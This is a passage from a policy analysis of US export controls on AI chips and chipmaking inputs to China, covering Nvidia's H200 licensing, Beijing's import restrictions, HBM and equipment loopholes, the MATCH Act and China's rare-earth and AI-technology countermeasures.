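However, Nvidia is an unusually favourable example for defenders of the controls, because the AI boom brought enough demand from American customers to replace the lost sales many times over. Most companies that lose a large customer do not see such a rise in demand elsewhere, and losing China would hurt Nvidia much more if American spending on data centres collapsed.

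Export controls appear to have hurt ordinary suppliers. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva studied American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. These suppliers lost stock market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell relative to those of other companies. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

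The two findings are compatible. The controls harmed some American companies, mostly smaller and less famous than Nvidia, but the harm hasn't extended to the research that keeps the United States ahead in AI chips. The second point matters more to the dispute over AI chips because ITIF's warning was about the American lead, not the welfare of suppliers in general.

### Chips that someone else would buy

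In 2026 supporters of denying chips to China could answer the complaint about lost sales more simply, by arguing that Nvidia could sell its chips to other customers. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, published that May by CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production had replaced electricity as the main limit on new AI computing power. TSMC's chief executive had said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. New factories take two to four years to build, and he did not expect supply to catch up until 2027.

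When production is fixed, a ban on one group of buyers changes who gets the chips much more than how many the company sells. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, American companies want 120 and Chinese companies want 30. Nvidia sells all 100 with or without a ban. If it would otherwise divide them in proportion to demand, the ban moves 20 chips from Chinese to American companies. Nvidia loses only whatever extra the Chinese buyers would have paid.

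In March 2026, with H200 sales to China held up, Nvidia moved production capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips, for which it had firm orders from OpenAI, Google and others. CNAS concludes that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies.

That doesn't hold for every chip. The H200 uses an older manufacturing process than Vera Rubin and an earlier type of high-bandwidth memory, so a factory can't quickly switch from making one to making the other. And once Nvidia has made an H200, refusing to sell it to China only frees it for another buyer, who may not want a chip from 2024.

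The argument also depends on the shortage lasting. After the remote-access rule of November 2026, sellers had Nvidia servers they couldn't find customers for, and rental prices fell. If that continues, Nvidia will again be unable to replace lost Chinese sales with sales to other buyers. CNAS's reply holds up well for most of 2026, but it didn't apply in early 2025, when Nvidia had a stock of H20s that nobody else wanted, and it may not apply in 2028.

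### How dependence is supposed to work

Huang and his allies argue for selling chips to China both for the revenue and because they expect the sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that dependence is mostly on software.

A developer usually writes an AI model in a general programming framework, which passes each operation to code written for a particular kind of chip. For Nvidia's chips, that code is part of CUDA, which includes large libraries that engineers have tuned over many years. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to find or write replacements, check that they give the same results, and then make them fast. The hardest code to move is what engineers wrote to get the most out of one chip, such as DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800. The company will also run into the kinds of faults that Nvidia's users found and fixed long ago.

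A company may stay with Nvidia even if Huawei offers a similar chip at a lower price, and each company that does so leaves Huawei with fewer users to help improve its software.

China's dependence on US chips gives Washington leverage only if a cutoff would hurt. But the more likely a cutoff seems, the more sensible it is to prepare for one, as Hirschman's account of trade and power implies. Suppose switching to Huawei's chips would cost a Chinese company $300 million, plus $100 million a year because the chips are worse. A sudden ban would cost it $1 billion if it hadn't switched. If the company sees a 5% chance of a ban each year, its expected loss from staying with Nvidia is $50 million a year, so it stays. If it sees a 30% chance, the expected loss is $300 million a year. Switching then saves it $200 million a year, and it recovers the initial $300 million in 18 months.

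The company could also prepare for a ban while still buying from Nvidia. If it spends the $300 million on making its software work on both American and Chinese chips, a ban would do it much less harm. Nvidia's sales would stay the same, but Washington would have lost most of its leverage. DeepSeek seems to be doing something like this, since it has adapted its main software tools to Huawei's chips while reportedly still preferring Nvidia's. High sales of American chips in China are therefore, on their own, poor evidence that Chinese companies depend on them.

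The Chinese government can overrule Chinese companies' choice of chips, and its interests differ from theirs. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) observes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have good reason to prefer Nvidia, because Huawei competes with them in cloud computing and AI. Relying on Huawei's chips would give a rival power over their business. Left to themselves, these companies would probably have stayed with Nvidia for years.

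China has protected a weaker domestic company before. For years it refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic card payments, so Chinese shops and customers had to use a worse local network while its owner, UnionPay, improved it. Mastercard processed its first domestic payment only in 2024, twelve years after China lost a World Trade Organization case over the restrictions, and Visa was still waiting for its licence in June 2026. Brookings thinks China is doing the same with chips. The comparison is a useful guide to Beijing's patience but a weaker guide to the likely result, because chipmakers, unlike UnionPay, need lithography machines that only one company in the world can make.

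### Washington approves the H200 and Beijing holds it back

The H200 was a real test of whether selling US chips would keep China dependent on them. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, and no Chinese chip matched it for training at the time.

The government collects its share through a 25% import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the licence requires Nvidia to bring them to the United States for inspection before they go to China, so the tariff applies. Officials may have chosen a tax on imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

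The first licences came in February 2026 and covered small amounts. Three months later Washington had approved about ten customers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. But by mid-May Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to a Chinese company, and it was still telling investors that it didn't know whether China would allow any imports. Trump said this was "because they chose not to", since China wanted to develop its own chips.

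The refusal to buy the H200 came more from Chinese officials than from Chinese companies. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and Brookings gives several likely reasons why it refused. Chinese officials wanted to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers, and they thought using AI models well across the economy mattered more than having the best ones. They had also seen the US government allow the H20, restrict it and allow it again within about a year, and they expected the same to happen with the H200.

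Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, adds that large purchases of the H200 could have slowed the move to Chinese chips and given developers less reason to adapt their software to them. Supporters of keeping China dependent hope for almost exactly this outcome. If Beijing refused the chips to prevent it, then Beijing agrees with Huang that buying US chips would keep China dependent.

Some sales of American AI chips to China have gone ahead since June, when Brookings said that American companies had "exactly zero market share" there and no prospect of recovering it. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Each company's American licence reportedly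 allowed up to 100,000, but Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing wanted most of these kept in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

In August, Nvidia left Chinese data-centre chips out of its forecast for the next quarter. It then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China under licence, about 2% of its revenue for the quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips.

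AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting China's approval. Meanwhile, dealers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before. Much higher memory prices worldwide explain some of the increase, but prices like these are hard to explain unless Chinese companies wanted many more H200s than their government was letting in.

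On 17 November Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's restrictions would be enough to explain the decision, since any more chips would have gone to a warehouse that was already full. Nvidia was also under pressure at home. Huang had resigned the week before, BIS had announced the remote-access rule a day earlier, and the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. Huang got his job back six days later, but his return does not affect the import approvals.

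### What the refusal shows, and what a better chip might change

Beijing gave up a lot of computing power by keeping the H200s out. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei was expected to produce in 2026, and Chinese developers were turning away customers for lack of chips. A government that only wanted to bargain, or to look defiant, would probably have let the chips in sooner. This is strong evidence that Beijing will accept slower progress in AI now to build up its own chip industry.

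Beijing's import policy is a serious problem for the dependence strategy because it gives China some of the benefit of American chips without the dependence. Beijing admitted a few H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to keep inference for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Inference needs far more chips and will probably be the larger market. If this division holds, American sales will help Chinese laboratories train better models while doing little to stop Huawei from gaining customers and experience. The quantities so far have been too small to help the laboratories much or hold Huawei back. Even 200,000 H200s would have added only about 5% to the computing power inside China in mid-2026.

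Supporters of dependence can fairly answer that nobody has tried their policy properly. They wanted steady sales over many years, but Washington offered Beijing the H200 only after three years of tightening controls and a sudden ban on the H20. Chinese officials might have been content to rely on Nvidia if Washington had never restricted it. This is far from certain, since China's plans for its own chip industry go back to 2014, but the H200 episode doesn't rule it out. The episode does make the policy harder to adopt now. Washington would have to persuade Beijing that it won't cut off the chips again, even though supporters justify the sales by the leverage Washington would get from being able to cut them off.

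Beijing might be more willing to admit a better chip. It admitted almost none of the licensed H20s but some of the H200s, which suggests that it considers how much better an American chip is than the Chinese alternatives. Chinese companies would certainly want Blackwell chips, since servers with them cost more than 20 million yuan on the black market, over three times as much as servers with H200s. But the evidence about Beijing covers only two chips, and China's shortage of computing power had worsened by the time it admitted some H200s, which may explain the difference. If Beijing does favor better chips, that undermines a policy of selling China somewhat weaker ones, because the chips it is most likely to accept are those that would most reduce the American lead.

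One large order doesn't fit this pattern. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. At list prices they would cost over $35 billion, well above Nvidia's revenue from China in any year so far. The companies evidently still want Nvidia's hardware and software, even if the chips are weaker. If Beijing lets the cards in and the companies use them for inference, the strategy of keeping China dependent will be more viable than the H200 episode suggests.

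## Which products to control, and what slow rule-making cost

Besides the H200, Washington can control the machines, software and memory used to make chips, and the data centres that rent chips out. These products have anywhere from one supplier in the world to dozens. Timing has mattered about as much as the choice of product. Chips and parts that China obtained while rules were late or incomplete probably account for 30% to 50% of the AI compute inside the country in the spring of 2026.

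### Six places to act

The delays in the table are rough judgements.

| Product or service | Main suppliers | Can China replace it? | Delay before a control hurts | Allies needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML alone for the finest lithography; five large companies for most of the rest | Not in advanced lithography; increasingly in etching and deposition | Years, or less if repairs stop | Netherlands, Japan | Rules that cover only some factories; repairs by allied companies |
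| Design software | Three | Partly | Until the next generation of chips | Few | Front companies |
| Foundry services (making chips to order) | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Partly, at SMIC | Months, once stocks run out | Taiwan, South Korea | Shell companies; exemptions for smaller chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Three | Hardly at all in 2025; much more by 2028 | About a year, while stocks last | South Korea, and Japan for the tools | Equipment for Chinese memory makers |
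| Finished AI chips | Mainly Nvidia and AMD | Partly, with Huawei's chips | Little at first, then more each year | Few for sales; many against smuggling | Smuggling and licences |
| Remote access | Dozens of data-centre companies | Only with scarce chips inside China | Weeks | Host countries such as Malaysia | Data centres in the United States |

HBM looks like the best product to control in the short run. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of it, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 if it had memory for every processor that China's advanced factories could produce, but only about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. Those factories also have to make phone chips, so 5 million is unrealistic, but even a quarter of that would be about four times what Chinese memory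 allows. Beijing also seems to see memory as the bottleneck. In trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Chip design software also has few suppliers, but its users are easier to hide. Chinese designers still depend on Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, according to an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for exporting its tools to a Chinese military university through front companies.

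Foundries have a similar problem with customers who lie. A January 2025 rule made them check who was ordering advanced chips, but it let unapproved Chinese designers order chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, or somewhat more if the chip had no HBM. The committee warned that a designer could stay under these limits and still get a chip that was faster than the export rules allow. The November 2026 rule has since narrowed these routes.

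A control on finished chips needs the least help from allies but is also the easiest for Washington to undo. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the policy change on chips like the H200 would shrink the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.5-fold. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them remotely from abroad.

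### Equipment first or chips first

The case for prioritizing equipment controls rests mainly on one success. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China, and no Chinese company has received one. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that ASML's chief executive said the ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. The ban covered the whole country, so nobody had to work out which Chinese factory a machine was really for.

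Equipment also matters more because it keeps producing chips. Suppose a factory has enough machines to process 10,000 wafers a month. About 80 dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) of the 910C's size fit on a wafer. If 18% of them work, the factory makes 144,000 good dies a month, enough for 72,000 chips with two dies each. A 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of an H100 on paper, so a year's output would equal roughly 650,000 H100s, if the factory can get the memory. The factory would add that much compute every year, while the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong would add about the same amount only once.

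This is why some people would sell chips but hold back tools. An H200 will be obsolete in a few years, and until then it may take a customer from Huawei. A lithography machine sold to SMIC, by contrast, helps Huawei serve more customers. AI Frontiers argues that anyone who hopes H200 sales will hold Huawei back should also want strict HBM controls, since the sales can only do so if Huawei is unable to match the chip.

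The argument for controlling chips first is that chip bans take effect sooner than equipment bans. Factories already have their machines, so a new equipment ban has little effect on this year's output, while a chip ban reduces the compute that Chinese developers can install next month. People who expect decisive AI systems by 2028 should therefore care most about chips, HBM and remote access, while those who expect a contest lasting decades should care more about equipment, because each year of delay also holds back the next generation of Chinese factories.

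The two kinds of control also depend on each other. The ban on using foreign foundries would do little to hinder Chinese designers if SMIC could buy any machine it wanted, and a ban on machines would be just as weak if Huawei could order its chips from Taiwan.

### The select committee's report and the MATCH Act

The House committee concluded that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western equipment, HBM, rented chips and copied model capabilities. It found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from five foreign toolmakers, whose largest customers included Chinese companies already under US restrictions.

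The committee is more convincing about chips than about models, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without distillation. It relied on an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis counted 805,000. The higher figure helps the committee's argument, because Huawei needed foreign dies and memory to reach it.

Much of the report is about rules that restrict some Chinese factories and not others. The chipmaker Huali, for example, was reportedly preparing to make 7-nanometre chips in Shanghai but was not on the Entity List. By the time governments agree that such a factory is advanced, it may already have all the machines it needs. American inspectors also can't easily trace a machine, because they need Beijing's permission to visit and Chinese security staff escort them.

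The committee's main remedy is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the bill would write the existing equipment controls into law, so no president could drop them alone. It would also extend the controls on the most important machines to all of China and give allies 150 days to match American rules. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. The House text, *MATCH Act* (2026), also finds that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components.

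The ban on repairs could have the largest effect. American toolmakers can no longer service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the service engineers are Chinese and would stay, and unauthorised suppliers already sell many of the parts. Chinese factories have also upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand components and outside engineers, according to a news report that the House committee cites. The lasers and other specialised parts of lithography machines would be harder to replace. A ban on repairs would probably reduce output and raise costs, with a small chance of much worse damage to SMIC.

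IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported in October that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales because of the bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

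By July, lawmakers had moved three export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thinks the MATCH Act is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026).

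### Four openings that China used

The October 2022 rule left the first loophole, which lasted a year. The rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. US officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip with about an eighth of the H100's computing power. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied. Gregory Allen of CSIS explains in his testimony *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive* (2025) that they were wrong because Nvidia could modify chips it had already made. Its chips contain fuses that let the company switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow the links without reducing computing power, and sold the result as the A800. It took the same approach with the H800, which DeepSeek later used.

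Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not change the limits until October 2023. In the 12 months through October 2023, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China, many of them A800s and H800s. A month before the change, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023) that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". Two years later, their firm, SemiAnalysis, judged that the controls had been effective in limiting Chinese chip production, largely because of HBM.

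The second opening was in equipment. According to the House committee, China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, though the share could also have risen because other customers bought less. Allen's industry sources told him that SMIC bought enough of these machines before the Dutch restrictions of 2023 to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month. After that, SMIC was limited by its access to American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection.

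SMIC found a way around that too. Two lesser-known Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, had legally bought such equipment by telling American suppliers that they would use it only for older types of chip. They had bought more than they needed because they expected further controls. According to Allen's sources, they agreed in late 2024 to sell some of it to SMIC and completed the sale in early 2025. The sources are anonymous, but his account fits the House committee's complaint that a rule about who may use a machine is hard to enforce once the machine is in China.

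Memory makers had an even clearer warning. AI Frontiers reports that the US government signalled for nine months that HBM controls were coming. BIS announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in that month. SemiAnalysis puts the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million stacks. A 910C uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips, and the last month's shipments were enough for 875,000. Some HBM kept arriving after the deadline. Taiwanese companies reportedly attached it loosely to very simple processors, from which buyers in China could remove it.

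The fourth case was more a failure of enforcement than a late rule. Huawei had been legally barred from ordering advanced chips from TSMC since 2020. But a Chinese design company, Sophgo, ordered nearly 3 million dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products, and the dies ended up with Huawei. Researchers found one of the dies inside a Huawei chip in October 2024, and the rule requiring foundries to check such customers came three months later. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips had one die and most of the 2025 chips had two, so TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all of them.

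### How much compute came through

ChinaTalk's count for the spring of 2026 includes roughly 240,000 H100-equivalents of legally imported chips other than H20s, most of them presumably A800s and H800s. Nvidia's sales suggest a similar number. If $6 billion of the $9 billion was spent on these chips, it would have bought 240,000 H800s at an assumed $25,000 each, or 500,000 A800s at an assumed $12,000 each. An A800 has about a third of the computing power of an H800, so the 500,000 A800s would amount to only about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

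Huawei's chips accounted for about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the same count. Nearly all of them needed foreign memory, and most probably contained TSMC dies. The dies and the memory can't be counted separately, because the same chip needs both.

| | High estimate (H100-equivalents) | Low estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| A800s and H800s | 240,000 | 160,000 |
| Huawei chips with TSMC dies or stockpiled memory | 700,000 | 380,000 |
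| Total | 940,000 | 540,000 |
| Share of AI compute inside China | 52% | 30% |
| Share including chips rented abroad | 33% | 19% |

The low estimate for Huawei treats only the last month's memory shipments as avoidable, which were 7 million of the 13 million stacks. Removing all this compute would have put Chinese models about one to two and a half months further behind, by the lag formula used earlier. The real effect would probably have been smaller, since Chinese companies would have smuggled or rented more chips to replace some of what they lost. This compute's share of China's total also shrinks as China adds newer chips.

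None of this includes the chipmaking equipment. SMIC's machines will keep making chips long after the last H800 is scrapped, so the delay that allowed the equipment purchases may prove the most damaging of the four. The damage depends on how fast China's memory supply grows.

### Whether the delays were worth it

In 2022 few of the officials regulating the chip industry knew it well, so it made sense to issue a rule, watch what companies did and correct it. A ChinaTalk commentary from December 2024 accepts this, and credits the October 2023 revision with closing major loopholes. But the need to learn explains only the first two months of the year that the A800 was on sale. The government took another ten months to act, even though it didn't need any foreign government's consent to restrict chips from an American company.

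The argument about allied consent is much stronger for equipment. If Washington had banned American equipment sales without the Dutch and Japanese, Chinese factories could have bought more from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The EUV ban, the most successful control, began with an agreement between governments. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments ordered them to continue and he gave up within months, according to ChinaTalk's article on the MATCH Act.

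Still, allies have often consented late or not at all. SemiAnalysis found that Japan and the Netherlands typically took six months to match a new American control, and sometimes never did. Meanwhile, Chinese companies rushed to order years' worth of machines. The delays protected Tokyo Electron and ASML, but American toolmakers lost sales to them, which also undermines the claim that gradual rules protect companies. In December 2024 BIS left CXMT, China's main hope for HBM, off the Entity List after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

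AI Frontiers concludes that speed should come before full allied approval. The record supports a narrower change, which is to shorten the delay between publishing a rule and applying it. Negotiating with allies takes time and usually alerts China, but it did not require BIS to give Samsung another month to ship once the HBM rule was public. BIS may have learned this. Its remote-access rule took effect three days after the agency filed it, although existing data centres got 90 days to apply for licences.

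The MATCH Act would repeat the older pattern. Chinese chipmakers have known about it since April 2026. If Congress passed it at the end of December and allies took their full 150 days, the new restrictions would start in late May 2027, almost 14 months after the bill appeared. At the 2024 rate, China would spend about $44 billion with the five big foreign toolmakers in that time, though the bill would restrict only part of what it buys. Congress could apply the restrictions from the day the bill becomes law, but the Dutch and Japanese would then have no time to adopt the same restrictions first.

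## How China's government has responded

China's government has put pressure on American chip companies, restricted exports of minerals and, most recently, drafted controls on its own AI technology. Only the rare-earth controls of 2025 clearly changed American policy, and China imposed the first of them more in response to President Trump's tariffs than to the chip controls.

| Date | Chinese measure | American or allied action before it |
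|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ban on Micron's chips in critical infrastructure | Chip controls of October 2022 |
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; antitrust investigation of Nvidia | New controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
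| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | Tariffs on Chinese goods |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign products containing Chinese ones | Wider Entity List; port fees on Chinese ships |
| October 2026 | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | No single trigger |

### Pressure on chip companies

In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron's memory chips had failed a cybersecurity review and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. Micron lost much of its business with Chinese data centres and was reportedly withdrawing from that market by late 2025. But the ban gave Washington little reason to change its policy. Samsung and SK Hynix could replace Micron in China, and Micron's loss of customers did not force any American factory to stop work. BIS tightened the chip controls five months after the ban.

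On 9 December 2024, a week after BIS restricted HBM, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, a condition that US law later made partly impossible to meet. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. The next month it opened a case against Qualcomm, and customs officers were reportedly searching shipments for Nvidia chips.

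The cost of these cases to Nvidia is hard to measure, because Beijing was already telling Chinese companies not to buy the H20. The cases were useful to Beijing mainly as concessions it could offer in negotiations with Washington. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

### Gallium, germanium and antimony

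Combs (2025), in *Cory Combs Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that since mid-2023 China had been using American dependence on its minerals to retaliate against technology controls and tariffs. Chinese exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in infrared optics, have needed licences since August 2023. China exported almost none of either metal in the first month.

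In December 2024, the day after the US rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), China's Commerce Ministry generally prohibited sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also banned exports of any dual-use item to US military users, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Antimony prices roughly tripled during 2024, though supply was already tight. The Biden administration did not relax its controls in response, and issued the AI Diffusion Rule within six weeks.

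### Why rare earths were stronger leverage

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in powerful magnets. In April 2025 China began to require licences to export seven of them. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year before, and American carmakers cut production (Fortune, 2025).

China makes more than 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets. Other countries have ore, but Asia Times attributes China's advantage to decades of investment in separating the metals and making magnets, which competitors can't quickly match. The rare-earth controls covered exports to every country, according to Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025). The gallium ban had applied only to the United States, so American buyers could look for intermediaries in other countries.

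A shortage of magnets also does far more damage than the magnets are worth. Suppose a car contains $100 of them and sells for $40,000. A factory that makes 1,000 cars a day would lose $40 million of output a day for lack of $100,000 of magnets, while China would give up only the $100,000. Guests on the Sinica Podcast discussed rare earths as an unusually cheap weapon for Beijing for similar reasons, in contrast to batteries, where China has much more to lose.

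Licensing rare-earth exports gives China more selective control than an embargo would. Officials can approve magnets for a carmaker, refuse them to a missile maker, and slow everything down before a negotiation. Applicants also have to tell Beijing who uses its materials and for what. Some earlier analysts expected an embargo to fail. The National Interest's *China's Rare Earth Dominance* called it a "crude weapon" that would hurt China more than the United States.

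On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry went much further, adding five elements and claiming authority over certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths supplied at least 0.1% of their value. Hyperdimensional's *Tough Rocks* explains that the rule covered advanced chips and anything with a possible military use. For a $35,000 AI chip, $35 of Chinese material would have been enough. Programmable Mutter argues that China was deliberately copying the United States. The rule closely resembled one from ten months earlier, in which BIS claimed authority over some foreign chipmaking machines if they contained a single American chip.

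It is unclear how much this rule could have harmed chipmaking. An analyst on ChinaTalk pointed out that chip factories use very small volumes of the restricted materials, which they might have bought elsewhere or in secret. The analyst expected worse disruption in the rest of the economy. China's leverage over chip policy therefore came mostly from industries that have little to do with AI.

### What Washington gave in return

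Trump reacted within hours by announcing 100% tariffs, but the two governments soon made a deal. In November 2025 China suspended the October controls for a year, along with the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept the April licensing system in force.

The US government suspended a rule it had issued ten days before China's October announcement. The rule extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which would have stopped many Chinese firms from buying through subsidiaries. This suspension is the best evidence that China can use rare earths to restrain American controls, because the two governments suspended their measures together and for the same period.

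The H20 is a less certain case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that renewed sales of the chip were part of the US deal with China over magnets. But he also argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology, and Huang had been lobbying for them, so Washington might have allowed them anyway. The H200 looks even less like a payment for minerals, because Trump approved its sale a month after the deal was in place and Beijing then kept most of the chips out.

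Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM, seemingly its top priority, but Washington kept the controls in place. So far, rare earths have helped China block a new control and perhaps obtain a chip that some American officials were happy to sell.

China's October rare earth controls did not prevent the US remote-access rule. China extended its suspension of the controls on 9 November 2026, but only until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS announced the rule a week later, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group considers it the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. On 23 November the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

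China's leverage may also weaken with use. UnHerd (2025) argued that Beijing had gone too far and would push Washington to develop its own supply, much as the chip controls pushed China to make its own chips. Resources for the Future suggests that China may favour only temporary restrictions. That would make sense, since a long shortage would give investors more reason than a short one to build competing refineries.

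### Controls on Chinese AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). The draft includes 23 AI technologies and is based on the Foreign Trade Law. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

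The ban would cover, among other things, models trained on the most sensitive national data. A licence requirement would cover the core technology of leading models and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the design of stacked AI chips. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, Rong reports that a model would count as leading if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train (about 30 times as many as DeepSeek's V3) or ranked among the ten best in the world.

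Kimi K3 is well over the parameter limit, but its published weights would be exempt because the draft excludes technology that is already public. The draft would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is also over the limit, because Baidu has not released its weights. Foreign customers could still use any of these models through an app or over the internet.

A failed takeover helps explain the draft. The Chinese start-up Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the companies to cancel the sale in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it would stay independent. The draft would give officials a clearer legal basis for stopping similar sales.

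The exemptions suggest that Beijing did not want to worsen its own chip shortage. In answers reprinted by 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry promised nearly automatic licences for Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad or have their chips made in foreign factories. A month later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it harder for Chinese companies to do either.

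The draft has had little visible effect so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Beijing could use the draft as leverage by stopping companies from publishing their best models, which many American businesses now use. Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and others limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But American companies could switch to American models much more easily than a carmaker can replace a magnet, though they would pay more.

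### What Beijing might have done anyway

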